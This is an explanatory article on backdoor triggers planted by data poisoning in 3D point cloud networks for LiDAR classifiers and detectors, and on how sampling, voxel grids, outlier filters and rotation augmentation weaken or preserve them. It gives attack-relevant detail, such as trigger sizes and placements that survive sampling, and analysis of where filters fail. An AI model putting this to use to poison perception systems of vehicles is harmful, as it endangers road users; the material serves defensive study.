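# How voxelization, downsampling and outlier filtering affect backdoor triggers in 3D point clouds

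## Point clouds, backdoor triggers and the steps before the network

A point cloud is a set of points in 3D space that trace the surfaces a sensor has measured. Self-driving cars and robots use neural networks to detect objects in point clouds, and the people who train those networks often gather data from many outside sources. Anyone who contributes data can try to plant a backdoor, which is behavior the network learns in training and shows only when its input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. The trigger can be a small cluster of extra points, a slight warp of a shape, or a change in how strongly points reflect the sensor's laser.

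Before a point cloud reaches the network's learned layers, preprocessing software crops it, thins it out or sorts its points into cells, and in some systems also deletes points that look like noise. Engineers adopted these steps to clean the data or make the network faster and more accurate, but they also discard or regroup points, so they can damage a trigger by accident. The question is which steps remove a trigger, which leave it working, and whether a defender can rely on the removal.

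### From laser pulses to points

A LiDAR scanner sends out laser pulses and times their return. The delay gives the distance to whatever the pulse hit, and distance and direction together give a point with coordinates x, y and z. The strength of the return adds a fourth number, the reflectance or intensity. The points have no natural order, and they become sparser with distance as the beams spread. Parsons and Li (2026), in *MIRAGE*, a recent attack on driving systems, note that the number of returns varies sharply with distance and type of object, and that pedestrians and cyclists yield far sparser clouds than cars do.

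Backdoor research uses point clouds of two very different sizes. A classifier names a single object, usually given as 1,024 or 2,048 points. A detector receives a street scene of roughly 100,000 points and has to draw a labeled box around every car, pedestrian and cyclist. The number of points in a scene depends on the sensor. In *3DSSD*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2020) count about 40,000 points per frame in the driving dataset nuScenes, and about 400,000 after the usual step of merging frames from the last half second. A cluster of 32 extra points thus adds about 1.6 percent to a 2,048-point object and about 0.03 percent to a scene of 100,000 points.

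Most of the experiments use two datasets, ModelNet and KITTI. ModelNet40 contains 12,311 computer-aided-design models of everyday objects in 40 categories, and ModelNet10 is a ten-category subset. Experimenters sample points from the surfaces of these models instead of scanning real objects, so the point clouds have no sensor noise, road surface or reflectance. Results on ModelNet alone are therefore weak evidence of how a system would perform on a vehicle. KITTI pairs LiDAR scans of real streets with camera images, with 7,481 pairs for training and 7,518 for testing, and marks cars, pedestrians and cyclists with boxes.

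### A pedestrian, a ball and a wrong label

Data poisoning means tampering with training data to change what a model learns. *A Backdoor Attack against 3D Point Cloud Classifiers* (Xiang, Miller and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with a pedestrian who carries a ball. The attacker takes some point clouds of pedestrians, adds a ball-shaped cluster at the same place in each, labels the results "car" and contributes them to a training set. The set also contains ordinary pedestrians with the correct label, and the network can fit both groups by treating the cluster as a sign of a car. After deployment, it classifies ordinary pedestrians correctly but classifies a pedestrian with a small ball beside them as a car.

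In their experiment, Xiang and colleagues inserted the points digitally. They cut objects out of KITTI scans, merged the labels into "human" and "vehicle", and trained a classifier on 1,800 clean clouds and 30 poisoned ones. It classified between 91.2 and 99.4 percent of the triggered humans as vehicles, depending on the shape of the cluster, while its accuracy on clean clouds stayed above 99 percent. On ModelNet40, they used 8,843 clean clouds and 15 poisoned ones. When they varied the number of poisoned clouds for three pairs of classes, eight were enough for a success rate above 80 percent.

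Those two percentages are the main measures in this literature. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs on which the model gives the attacker's chosen output. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without a trigger. The attacker needs it to stay high because a model that fails ordinary tests is unlikely to be deployed. Papers differ slightly in which test inputs they count towards the attack success rate. Xiang and colleagues count only objects from the class under attack (the humans, in the example), whereas *PointBA* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2021) counts test data from every class.

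A detector doesn't give each scan a single label, so Parsons and Li had to define a successful attack. They count one only if the detector misses the triggered pedestrian or cyclist and also reports a car within three meters of the trigger. After they poisoned 16 of 3,260 training scans, the attack succeeded on 63 percent of triggered pedestrians and 83 percent of triggered cyclists. Detection quality on clean scans, measured as mean average precision, fell by 6.1 points to 57.5. They describe this as close to the unpoisoned model, though a careful trainer might well notice the drop. The whole study ran in simulation, and its trigger of about 1,000 points is far larger than the clusters in the classifier experiments.

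### Three families of trigger

The ball is a cluster trigger, a group of extra points on or near an object. Xiang and colleagues used 32 points in most of their attacks. Li and colleagues replaced up to 5 percent of a cloud's points with points on a small sphere, so the total number of points stayed the same.

A deformation trigger moves existing points without adding any. The simplest version, also from Li and colleagues, rotates the whole object by about ten degrees around the vertical axis. Gao, Bai and colleagues (2022) describe a subtler one in *Imperceptible and Robust Backdoor Attack in 3D Point Cloud*. They pick several anchor points spread over the object and, for each anchor, make a copy of the cloud that is slightly rotated and rescaled around it. They then blend the copies into one shape, where each point's new position depends mostly on the copies with the nearest anchors. This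 produces a smooth warp that no single rotation of the object can reproduce.

Reflectance triggers change the returned laser intensity of points without moving them. In *Stealthy and Robust Backdoor Attack against 3D Point Clouds*, Ning, Xie and colleagues (2024) added a constant to the intensity of a subset of points. On KITTI objects, the backdoored classifier misclassified 98.7 percent of triggered clouds. Its accuracy on clean clouds was 86.5 percent, compared with 86.7 percent without an attack. ModelNet has no intensity values, so the team instead shifted the surface normal, a vector that records which way the surface faces at each point. The ModelNet experiments show that extra per-point features can carry a trigger, but they did not test laser intensity.

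Preprocessing helped drive this sequence of designs. According to Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *Information Blackhole*, early triggers used clusters and rotations, which geometric preprocessing or random rotation during training can weaken, while later triggers sit in the local shape of the surface or in the extra features.

### What the attacker controls

Unless otherwise stated, the attacker contributes training data but does not control training. Xiang and colleagues assume the attacker is one of many data donors, does not know the network's architecture or training settings, and has no access to the other donors' clean data. The attacker can still collect similar data and train a stand-in model on it to work out where to place a trigger.

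Gao and colleagues point out that the trainer may preprocess the poisoned samples before the model receives them. If P is the preprocessing, f the network and T the operation that inserts the trigger, then training adjusts f so that f(P(x)) matches the label y across all training examples, including the poisoned ones. After deployment, the attack works if f(P(T(x))) equals the attacker's chosen class. The trigger therefore has to survive preprocessing that the attacker does not choose, both during training, so that the network can learn it, and after deployment, so that it can activate the backdoor.

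Other papers assume a weaker or stronger attacker. Parsons and Li's attacker cannot change the labels. The poisoned scans show cars with the trigger attached and the correct label "car", and the network still learns to associate the trigger with cars. In *Information Blackhole*, the attacker may be the company that trains the model and can change the training procedure. Such an attacker could presumably choose the preprocessing too, so success under those conditions is poor evidence that a trigger survives preprocessing that someone else chose.

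An adaptive attacker may also know or guess P and design the trigger to pass through it. The attacker can make an informed guess because the common pipelines are public. Xiang and colleagues already planned for random thinning and a filter that deletes isolated points.

### The classifier's pipeline

The first step for a classifier is to isolate the object. For KITTI, Xiang and colleagues kept the points inside each labeled box and aligned the objects. ModelNet objects are already isolated, so they need no cropping. Sampling then gives the clouds equal numbers of points so that the networks can process them in batches. For ModelNet40, Xiang and colleagues drew 1,024 of the 2,048 points at random. For KITTI, they used only objects with at least 256 points, kept 256 points from each, and passed 128 of those to the network. They inserted the trigger before the final sampling step in both training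 and testing, so their success rates already include the loss of about half the trigger's points.

Many pipelines also normalize the cloud by centering it and rescaling it to a standard size. Gao and colleagues fit each object into a ball of radius one, while Li and colleagues use a cube with sides of length one. Normalization keeps proportions, so a cluster stays in the same place relative to the object and a warped shape stays warped. But an extra point far outside the object would shrink everything else, because the outermost points set the scale.

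The learned layers come next. PointNet, the oldest of the three classifiers that recur in these experiments, applies one small network to every point separately and then keeps only the largest value of each feature across the cloud. PointNet++ repeats that procedure in small neighborhoods and then in larger ones. DGCNN connects each point to its nearest neighbors and computes features from the connections. PointNet's use of the largest values helps explain why a trigger can be so small. A few points that produce those values can determine the result, however many ordinary points surround them.

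### The detector's pipeline

*PointPillars* (Lang, Vora and colleagues, 2018) describes a detector that many later attacks have targeted. On KITTI, the detector uses only the points within the camera's view, because the annotators labeled only objects visible there. For cars, it then crops the scene to a box that extends 70.4 meters ahead, 40 meters to either side, and from 3 meters below the scanner to 1 meter above it. It divides the ground into 16-centimeter squares and groups the points above each square into a full-height cell called a pillar. The crop has room for 220,000 pillars, but only 6,000 to 9,000 contain points in a typical scan. The detector keeps at most 12,000 pillars and at most 100 points in each, and drops any surplus at random.

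None of the steps so far involve learning. A small PointNet-like layer then summarizes each pillar as a list of features, and the rest of the network processes the pillars as pixels in an overhead image.

*SECOND* (Yan, Mao and Li, 2018) also divides height, so its cells are small boxes, or voxels, and it saves time by computing only where there are points. 3DSSD, by Yang and colleagues, uses no grid on KITTI. It keeps about 16,000 random points per scene, then thins them inside the network, mainly by farthest-point sampling, which picks points one at a time, each as far as possible from those already chosen. On the denser nuScenes scans, it divides space into 10-centimeter voxels and takes one random point from each voxel it keeps. All three detectors date from 2018 to 2020 and are no longer the strongest available, but Parsons and Li still chose PointPillars and SECOND as their targets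 in 2026 and used 3DSSD to design the trigger.

### Which steps are always there

| Step | Classifier | Detector | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping | To one object | To a fixed range | Standard for real scans |
| Sampling | To a fixed number of points | To a fixed number (3DSSD), or only where cells overflow (PointPillars) | Always present in point-based networks |
| Voxels or pillars | Not in the three networks above | PointPillars, SECOND | Always present in grid-based networks |
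| Normalization | Usual | Not for the whole scene | Standard for classifiers |
| Outlier removal | Sometimes | Sometimes | Optional |
| Ground removal | Not needed | Mostly in older systems | Optional |

Each of these networks needs either sampling or a grid, so an attacker can count on one of them being present. Outlier removal, which deletes points unusually far from their neighbors, is optional. Gao and colleagues call it a common configuration, but neither the standard PointPillars recipe nor Xiang and colleagues' basic classifier pipeline includes it. Ground removal has a longer history. Lang and colleagues write that traditional LiDAR systems first subtracted the background and then grouped the remaining points into objects. Their own detector keeps the road points and processes them in its learned layers.

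Published claims about the optional filter conflict. Li and colleagues found that outlier removal hardly affected their ball trigger, whose success rate fell by roughly 8 percent only when the filter compared each point with 20 neighbors. Gao and colleagues, and later Ning and colleagues, state that the same kind of filter easily removes the same kind of trigger. Different settings may explain some of the disagreement. Timing may also contribute, because a trainer can run the filter on the training data, on the inputs after deployment, or on both.

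## Filtering during training and filtering at deployment

Papers on point cloud backdoors place statistical outlier removal at different stages. *STONE* (2025), which presents another attack on classifiers, lists it among the defenses that clean data before training, while Parsons and Li list it among those that clean inputs after deployment. Filtering the training data can stop a network from learning the backdoor, whereas filtering after deployment can only remove the trigger from inputs to a network that has already learned the backdoor. A reported success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing when the filter ran.

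### What it means for a trigger to survive

"Survival" can refer to any of four things:

- Presence: some of the trigger is still in the cloud after preprocessing, whether as extra points, moved points or altered reflectance.
- Influence: what remains changes the features that the network computes.
- Learning: during training, the network came to associate those features with the attacker's class.
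- Activation: the network outputs that class for a particular triggered input.

The attack success rate measures only activation, and each of the others can hold without the one after it.

PointNet keeps only the largest value of each feature across all points, so a trigger has no effect if ordinary points supply all of those values, even when every trigger point is still there.

A trigger can also affect a network that never learned it. A ball beside a pedestrian may change the features in a network trained on clean data, but that network has not learned to associate balls with cars. Xiang and colleagues ran a harder test on PointNet++ and DGCNN models with no backdoor by adding 32 points to each test cloud in positions chosen to fool a stand-in model. In each of 18 tests, the models predicted the attacker's class at most 45 percent of the time, and in five they never did.

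The clearest example of a backdoor that is learned but not activated comes from images. In *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020) trained networks to associate a three-by-three-pixel square in one corner with a chosen class. When they moved the square by two or three pixels in the test images, the attack's success rate fell from 100 percent to below 50 percent. The square was intact and the backdoor was still in the network, but the square often failed to activate it from the new position.

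### A filter used only in training

If a filter deletes the ball from every poisoned sample before training, the network cannot learn to associate the ball with the target label. The deployed model should then behave normally even if an attacker presents the complete trigger and no filter removes it. The model also keeps this protection if someone copies it into another pipeline.

The filter has to catch nearly all the poisoned samples, though. Eight were enough for some of the attacks by Xiang and colleagues. *Stealthy Patch-Wise Backdoor Attack in 3D Point Cloud via Curvature Awareness* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that hides a deformation trigger in the parts of an object where the curvature varies most. Cutting the share of poisoned samples from 10 percent to 2.5 percent lowered its success rate only from 97.97 to 96.27 percent. A filter that missed a quarter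 of the poisoned samples might therefore leave the backdoor almost intact. The comparison is imperfect because the attacker in that paper also controls the training process, and because the samples that the filter did clean would stay in the training set and might weaken the association between the trigger and the target label.

### A filter used only at deployment

When filtering happens only at deployment, the network trains on intact triggers and learns the backdoor in full. Xiang and colleagues tested the same models with and without a filter on the test inputs. In one attack, meant to make the model classify sofas as monitors, the success rate was 95 percent without the filter and 2 percent with it. The filter did not change the model itself, so an engineer who later removed the filter to save time, loosened its threshold or reused the model elsewhere without it would bring the attack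 back.

Feng and colleagues also filtered only at deployment, and the ball trigger still worked on nearly half of the inputs. For all five attacks they compare, they report the same clean accuracy with and without the filter, to two decimal places, probably because they filtered only the triggered clouds. Their results are therefore little evidence of how the filter affects accuracy on ordinary inputs.

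### A filter used at both stages

If a filter runs in both training and deployment, the attack fails when either pass removes the trigger. The two passes aren't independent, though, because a trigger that gets through a filter in training will usually get through the same filter at deployment.

Applying the same operation during training and at deployment can help the attacker if the operation changes the trigger without deleting it. In the image experiments, Li and colleagues first flipped only the test images, which cut the success rate of the corner square from 100 to 1.1 percent. They then also applied random flips and shrinking to the training images, both clean and poisoned. The network learned the altered versions of the square, and the success rate on flipped test images returned to 100 percent.

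Random sampling may have a similar effect on a cluster trigger. If the pipeline resamples a poisoned cloud on every pass through the training data, the network trains on many different parts of the cluster, all with the attacker's label. When sampling keeps half the points, each trigger point is missing about half the time, so the network does better if it responds to whichever points are left. Sampling at deployment leaves another partial cluster, much like those from training.

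This account is an inference, but the results fit it. Xiang and colleagues sampled in both training and testing, and their attacks still worked. Feng and colleagues randomly deleted up to 20 percent of the points during training, and the ball trigger's success rate was 99.39 percent, compared with 98.87 percent without the deletion. Neither team tested the account directly by training one network on sampled clouds and another on full ones, then giving both the same thinned triggers. The argument doesn't apply to a filter that removes the whole cluster, because no partial trigger would be left to learn.

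### When training rotations cover the trigger

Augmentation means making random changes to training samples so that the network handles more variety. Rotating an object deletes no points, but it can still prevent the network from learning the trigger. Gao and colleagues showed this using a trigger that rotates the object by 10 degrees. They trained with three ranges of random rotation and measured the attack's success rate for each. The two middle columns below are calculated by adding the random rotation to the trigger's 10 degrees, since their training formula applies preprocessing to samples that already contain the trigger.

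| Random rotation in training | Angles of clean objects | Angles of poisoned objects | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 degrees | 0 to 10 | 10 to 20 | 97.5% |
| 0 to 20 degrees | 0 to 20 | 10 to 30 | 11.7% |
| 0 to 360 degrees | Any | Any | 3.4% |

With the narrowest range, the angles of clean and poisoned objects overlap only at 10 degrees, so the network can treat a larger angle as a sign of the attacker's class. With a range of 20 degrees, many correctly labeled clean objects are also rotated by 10 to 20 degrees. If a tenth of the training set is poisoned, as in the main experiments by Gao and colleagues, clean objects outnumber poisoned ones by nine to one at those angles. The best guess for an object rotated by 12 degrees is then its true class. The trigger still changes the features, but it no longer predicts the attacker's label. Gao and colleagues give essentially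 the same explanation, that augmentation produces clean samples that resemble the poisoned ones, so the network can't learn a stable association.

The result at the edge of the range is less certain. Feng and colleagues also trained with rotations of up to 10 degrees, and the same kind of trigger succeeded only 7.66 percent of the time. A 10-degree trigger is exactly at the limit of that range, so small differences in method could matter. One possible difference is whether the random rotation goes in one direction or both, since that changes which angles clean and poisoned objects share. *iBA* (2024) states that ordinary rotation augmentation can easily nullify these triggers. That seems right for ranges that extend well past the trigger angle, but the 97.5 percent result shows that a narrow range may not be enough.

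Two other results from Feng and colleagues support the idea of coverage. When they rotated training objects by up to 10 degrees around all three axes, instead of only the vertical one, the rotation trigger's success rate was 30.51 percent. Random rotations around three axes seldom combine into a pure 10-degree turn around the vertical, so fewer clean objects would have looked like triggered ones. When they rotated objects only around the vertical axis, the ball trigger's success rate was 98.95 percent. Rotation doesn't add a ball next to an object, so the augmentation created no clean samples with that trigger.

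The same reasoning may explain a result with reflectance triggers. Ning and colleagues tested a defense that adds random noise to the reflectance of every point in a cloud. When they used it in training on KITTI, triggers that shifted 200 to 800 points still succeeded on 83 to 84 percent of inputs, but a trigger that shifted all 1,024 points succeeded on only 32.86 percent. Their description suggests that the noise moved all the values in a cloud together. If so, it gave clean clouds the same kind of overall shift as the 1,024-point trigger, but not the contrast between shifted and unshifted points that the smaller triggers create. Noise added only at deployment didn't help unless it happened to roughly cancel the attacker's shift.

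### The wrong label left behind

Deleting a trigger from a poisoned sample doesn't correct the sample's label. In the ModelNet10 experiments by Gao and colleagues, the attacker's target class was "table" and 10 percent of the training samples were poisoned. If a filter removes the trigger ball from a poisoned chair, it leaves an ordinary chair labeled "table" in the training set. The backdoor may be gone, but the network still trains on wrong labels. Filtering would not have this side effect against an attack that keeps the correct labels, like the one by Parsons and Li.

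This could explain an odd pattern in their clean accuracy. PointNet++ scored 93.2 percent with either the ball or the deformation trigger in its training data. With outlier removal added to training, accuracy fell to 84.4 percent with the ball but only to 92.9 percent with the deformation, a smooth warp that the filter leaves in place. The filter alone can't account for the difference, because both models trained with it. Gao and colleagues say that damage to the trigger makes clean and poisoned samples hard to tell apart, but attributing the lost accuracy to wrong labels is an inference they don't make.

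Gao and colleagues report results for other networks only with outlier removal combined with random rotation of up to 20 degrees, so the losses below aren't due to the filter alone. Each cell gives the fall in clean accuracy in percentage points, first with the ball trigger and then with the deformation trigger. PointCNN is a fourth classifier, and ShapeNetPart is a dataset of objects in 16 categories.

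| Network | ModelNet10 | ModelNet40 | ShapeNetPart |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 8.3 / 3.3 | 7.7 / 1.4 | 4.7 / 0.4 |
| PointNet++ | 10.1 / 0.8 | 11.2 / 2.4 | 10.8 / 0.3 |
| DGCNN | 1.3 / 0.0 | 3.5 / 1.3 | 4.9 / 0.5 |
| PointCNN | 9.8 / 2.5 | 5.0 / 1.8 | 2.7 / 0.1 |

The loss is larger with the ball in all twelve comparisons, as expected if wrong labels cause the loss. But DGCNN lost only 1.3 points on ModelNet10, even though the ball attack failed there too. DGCNN should have received about as many wrong labels as PointNet++, which lost 10.1 points, so the number of wrong labels can't determine the size of the loss on its own. Networks may differ in how closely they fit mislabeled examples.

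Heavier augmentation also reduced the loss of accuracy. When Gao and colleagues added rotation around all three axes and random scaling, PointNet++ recovered to 90.8 percent accuracy with the ball, and the attack still failed. The wrong labels were presumably still in the training data, but a network has more trouble memorizing a sample's label when it rarely receives the same version of that sample twice.

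The KITTI results of Ning and colleagues support the explanation less. They poisoned 5 percent of the samples and trained PointNet with outlier removal, which almost eliminated the ball attack. Clean accuracy fell only from 86.80 to 85.87 percent. With the 10-degree rotation trigger, which the filter barely affected, clean accuracy fell slightly more, from 85.74 to 84.51 percent. Any harm from wrong labels was too small to stand out, perhaps because there were half as many of them or because the dataset was different.

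Gao and colleagues describe their preprocessing as part of training and don't mention filtering the triggered test inputs. If those inputs were unfiltered, the ball's low success rate means that the network mostly failed to learn the backdoor. If they were filtered, the network might have learned the backdoor but not received the trigger. The fall in clean accuracy suggests that the network failed to learn the backdoor, at least for PointNet++. If the balls had stayed in the training data, the network could have used them to fit the false "table" labels without confusing ordinary chairs with tables.

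## Random sampling and farthest-point sampling

Pipelines for point-based networks sample every point cloud, even when no one suspects an attack. Random sampling ignores where points lie, so its effect on a cluster trigger can be calculated with simple probability. Farthest-point sampling depends on the layout of the cloud, and whether any of the trigger remains can depend on how far the cluster is from the object.

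### How many trigger points random sampling leaves

Suppose a cloud of N points includes m trigger points, and the pipeline keeps n points chosen uniformly at random. The fraction kept is q = n/N. Each trigger point survives with probability q, so the expected number of survivors is qm. If the points survived independently of each other, the chance of losing all of them would be (1 − q)^m. They aren't quite independent, because the pipeline never picks the same point twice. The exact chance is

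(N − n)/N × (N − n − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − n − m + 1)/(N − m + 1).

The first factor equals 1 − q and the later ones are slightly smaller, so the short formula's value is slightly too high. The difference is negligible for a small trigger in a large cloud.

The table applies the short formula to two cases. One is an object of 2,048 points cut in half, as in the ModelNet40 experiments by Xiang and colleagues. The other is an illustrative street scene of 120,000 points cut to 16,384, close to the number that 3DSSD keeps on KITTI.

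| | 2,048 points cut to 1,024 | 120,000 points cut to 16,384 |
|---|---|---|
| Fraction kept | 50% | 13.7% |
| Expected survivors of 5 trigger points | 2.5 | 0.7 |
| Chance that all 5 vanish | 3.1% | 48% |
| Expected survivors of 32 trigger points | 16 | 4.4 |
| Chance that all 32 vanish | About 1 in 4 billion | 0.9% |

A trigger point's chance of surviving random sampling depends on the fraction of points kept, not on the size of the cloud. On average, random sampling removes the same share of trigger points and ordinary points, so it doesn't dilute the trigger. A cluster that makes up 1.5 percent of an object before sampling still makes up about 1.5 percent afterwards. In the street scene, cropping first would leave fewer points to choose from and so raise each trigger point's chance of surviving.

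A vehicle also scans the same scene repeatedly, and each scan gets a new random sample. If five trigger points appear in each of ten scans, the chance that sampling removes all five every time is less than 0.1 percent, but the chance that all ten samples contain at least one is only about 0.14 percent. Sampling at this rate would therefore do little against an attacker who needs one wrong output, but much more against one who needs the error to persist. With 32 trigger points, the chance that all ten samples contain at least one would rise to about 91 percent.

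Some training recipes vary the fraction of points kept. *PointNet++* (Qi, Yi and colleagues, 2017) drew a new deletion rate between 0 and 95 percent for each training cloud. This would delete all of a 5-point trigger in about 13 percent of clouds, compared with 2.4 percent at a fixed rate of 47.5 percent, the average of that range. The varying rate deletes more triggers because most of the losses come from the few clouds with very heavy deletion. Clouds that lose the whole trigger would still keep the attacker's label. The varying rate would delete all of a 32-point trigger in only 0.6 percent of clouds.

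### Thirty-two points and four shapes

Xiang and colleagues expected this loss and made the cluster large enough to withstand it. Their stand-in model was a PointNet trained on 1,000 clouds for ModelNet40 and 200 for KITTI. They used it to look for a position near the objects under attack where an extra point would make the model slightly more likely to predict the attacker's class.

They then ran 36 attacks, using four cluster shapes for each of seven class pairs from ModelNet40 and for both directions between "human" and "vehicle" on KITTI. Despite the sampling, every attack succeeded on at least 87 percent of triggered test clouds against all three networks. Training on poisoned samples lowered each network's clean accuracy by at most 1.3 percentage points.

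The average success rates on ModelNet40 show little effect of shape:

| Cluster before sampling | PointNet | PointNet++ | DGCNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 points evenly spaced on a sphere | 94.0% | 94.6% | 93.2% |
| 32 random points on a sphere | 96.0% | 96.9% | 93.9% |
| 32 random points inside a ball | 94.9% | 96.9% | 96.1% |
| Random points on half a sphere | 96.0% | 93.7% | 93.7% |

The half sphere imitates the side of a ball that faces a scanner. It keeps about 16 of the 32 points on average, and sampling then leaves about eight. On ModelNet40, the smaller trigger made no consistent difference. On KITTI, the half sphere had the lowest average for all three networks, with gaps of 1.6 to 4.5 points. Sampling should remove the whole trigger in only about one cloud in 5,000, which is too rare to explain these gaps. Having fewer trigger points left may have lowered the averages, but each KITTI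 average covers just two attacks.

The KITTI clusters were also much larger relative to the object. Adding 32 points to a 256-point cloud makes the trigger 11 percent of the points, so the KITTI results don't show that a trigger of 1 or 2 percent would work equally well on real scans.

For three of the four shapes, Xiang and colleagues drew new random points for each cloud, so no two poisoned samples had exactly the same arrangement even before sampling. The networks still learned the backdoor. Position mattered more than arrangement. In a test with chairs as the objects and "toilet" as the attacker's class, they tried 50 random positions at the same average distance from the chairs as their chosen position. The best reached 91 percent, compared with 94 percent for the chosen position, and some did far worse. Random sampling changes the cluster's arrangement but barely moves it, which helps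 explain why it does so little damage.

### Smaller clusters

To find out how many points the attack needed, Xiang and colleagues varied the cluster from 5 to 40 points in steps of five for three ModelNet40 attacks, all using random points inside a ball. They did not use an outlier filter, and such filters make small clusters much less reliable. All three attacks had success rates above 80 percent at every cluster size. The results appear only as curves, but Xiang and colleagues describe a drop of about 3 percentage points with the 5-point cluster, consistent with the 3 percent chance that sampling removes all of it.

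The result also suggests that one surviving trigger point was often enough to activate the backdoor. When sampling keeps half the points, a 5-point cluster loses all its points in 1 case out of 32 and keeps exactly one in 5 cases out of 32. If the network needed at least two trigger points, the attack would fail on about 19 percent of clouds for that reason alone. With 32 trigger points, the three attacks succeeded on 94 to 100 percent of clouds. Reducing those rates by 19 percent would put at least two of the attacks below 80 percent, which didn't happen. This reasoning assumes that the backdoor was otherwise as reliable with five points as with 32.

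Li and colleagues also tried a single-point trigger and described its results as comparable to those of their other triggers. They appear to have inserted the point into clouds that already had their final 1,024 points, so their result is evidence that a single point can activate a backdoor, but not that the point would survive sampling.

Gao and colleagues tested random sampling as a defense during training, using PointNet++ on ModelNet10 and a trigger ball of about ten points in a cloud of 1,024. The attack succeeded on 100 percent of triggered inputs, the same as without sampling. They used the default settings of an earlier defense and don't say how many points it deleted. If it kept half, this result is expected from the formula, since sampling would remove all ten trigger points in only about one cloud in a thousand.

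Random sampling didn't strengthen other defenses in Gao and colleagues' tests either. Outlier removal and random rotation together reduced the ball's success rate to 11.7 percent, but the rate was 38.3 percent with random sampling added. They don't explain the increase, and with one result for each setting, it could partly be variation between training runs.

### Why a few survivors can decide the output

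The explanation lies in PointNet's max pooling, the step that keeps only the largest value of each feature. If h(x) is the list of K feature values for a point x, and γ stands for the final layers, the output for a cloud S is

f(S) = γ(max h(x) over all x in S).

Qi, Su and colleagues (2016) proved in *PointNet* that at most K points determine this output. The proof selects one point that supplies the largest value for each of the K positions. These are the critical points, and there are fewer than K of them if one point is selected for several positions. Deleting any other point leaves every maximum, and so the output, unchanged. Adding a point also changes nothing if none of its K values exceeds the current maximum at its position.

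In the tested network, K was 1,024, so the limit alone rules out very little for a cloud of 1,024 points. But in the visualizations, the critical points trace a rough skeleton of the object, and many other points go unused. The proof covers the basic network. The full version also has small alignment networks that rotate or stretch the input, although these use max pooling too.

A trigger affects the basic network only if at least one of its points is critical. If PointNet averaged the features instead of max pooling them, one point among 1,024 would contribute less than 0.1 percent of each average. But max pooling was more accurate in a comparison by Qi and colleagues, reaching 87.1 percent on ModelNet40, while averaging reached 83.8 percent.

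Trigger points in a tight cluster also have similar coordinates, so they tend to produce similar values of h. If sampling deletes the point that produced a maximum, a surviving neighbor can produce nearly the same value. Deleting ordinary points can only lower the maxima that the trigger has to exceed. Sampling can therefore remove most of a cluster and leave its effect on the features almost intact.

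Xiang and colleagues checked this by passing one poisoned sample from each of the 36 attacks through the corresponding backdoored PointNet, and found trigger points among the critical points every time. The check doesn't measure how many trigger points each network needed, and it covers only PointNet. PointNet++ and DGCNN also use max pooling, but over local neighborhoods, so the proof doesn't directly apply to them.

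The same property makes PointNet tolerant of missing data. When Qi and colleagues randomly deleted half the points from ordinary test objects, PointNet's accuracy fell by only 3.7 percentage points. The accuracy of VoxNet, an older classifier that sorts points into voxels, fell from 86.3 to 46.0 percent. But tolerance of random deletion doesn't protect a model when an attacker chooses the points. *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Point Sets* (2019) reports that attacks targeting the critical points succeeded against PointNet-style models.

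### How farthest-point sampling chooses

*An Adjustable Farthest Point Sampling Method for Approximately-sorted Point Cloud Data* (2022) describes the standard algorithm:

1. Choose the first point at random.
2. For every other point, store the distance to the chosen point.
3. Choose the point with the largest stored distance.
4. Compare each remaining point's stored distance with its distance to the new choice, and keep the smaller of the two.
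5. Repeat the last two steps until there are enough points.

In a one-dimensional example, a cloud has ordinary points at each integer from 0 to 10 and a three-point trigger at 20, 20.1 and 20.2. If farthest-point sampling starts at 0 and keeps four points, it next chooses 20.2, the farthest point from 0. It then chooses 10, which is 10 units from its nearest chosen point, and finally 5, so one trigger point remains. A random choice of four of the 14 points would lose the whole trigger 33 percent of the time.

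Let d be the largest stored distance when the algorithm stops. Every point in the cloud then lies within d of a chosen point. In the example, d is 2.

**Sampling keeps at least one point from a trigger cluster that is farther than d from every point outside it.** By the definition of d, each trigger point has a chosen point within distance d, and only points in the cluster are that close.

**A cluster narrower than d keeps at most one point.** Each new choice can only shorten the stored distances, so the largest one never increases. It ends at d, so it was at least d at every earlier step, and the algorithm always picked a point at least d from all the earlier choices. Any two chosen points are therefore at least d apart, so a cluster whose points are all less than d from each other can't contain two of them.

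A cluster that is both isolated and narrow in this sense keeps exactly one point, whether it started with five or 500.

### Isolated points and near-duplicates

Farthest-point sampling favors isolated points because their stored distances stay large until the algorithm picks them or a point close to them. It is certain to keep a single stray point farther than d from the rest of the cloud. Random sampling would keep the same point with probability q, which is 13.7 percent in the street-scene example. Farthest-point sampling therefore preserves the kind of point that an outlier filter is designed to delete.

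Adding more points in the same place, or exact copies of one point, improves a trigger's chances of surviving random sampling but not farthest-point sampling. Once farthest-point sampling has picked one point from a tight cluster, the stored distances of the others are no larger than the width of the cluster, so it won't pick another until no point in the cloud has a larger stored distance.

Farthest-point sampling isn't guaranteed to keep any points from a trigger close to the object. If an ordinary point lies within d of the cluster, the algorithm may choose that point and never select one from the trigger. As a rough estimate for a street scene, 16,384 points spread as evenly as possible over 70 by 80 meters of flat ground would be about 0.6 meters apart. Real scans leave much of the ground empty, which would make d smaller, but walls and vehicles add surfaces to cover, which would make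 it larger. A ball held against a pedestrian could be narrower than d and closer than d to the body. Farthest-point sampling would then keep at most one of its points, while random sampling would keep about four out of 32 on average.

Computation time limits the use of farthest-point sampling on whole scenes. Unlike random sampling, which calculates no distances, farthest-point sampling calculates one for every point in the cloud each time it selects a point. Reducing 120,000 points to 16,384 therefore takes about two billion distance calculations.

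### Comparing the two methods

The table gives the number of trigger points each method should leave when random sampling keeps half the cloud. "Narrow" means narrower than d, and "isolated" means farther than d from every ordinary point.

| Trigger | Random sampling | Farthest-point sampling |
|---|---|---|
| One isolated point | 1, half the time | 1 |
| 32 points, narrow and isolated | About 16 | 1 |
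| 32 points, narrow and near the object | About 16 | 0 or 1 |
| 32 points, wide and isolated | About 16 | At least 1, often more |

A brief search found no experiment that applied both methods to the same triggers, so the comparisons in this section are predictions about which points remain, not measured attack success rates. The closest result comes from Qi and colleagues' tests of PointNet on objects without triggers. With half the points missing, accuracy fell by 2.4 percentage points under farthest-point sampling and 3.8 under random sampling, probably because farthest-point sampling covers the object more evenly.

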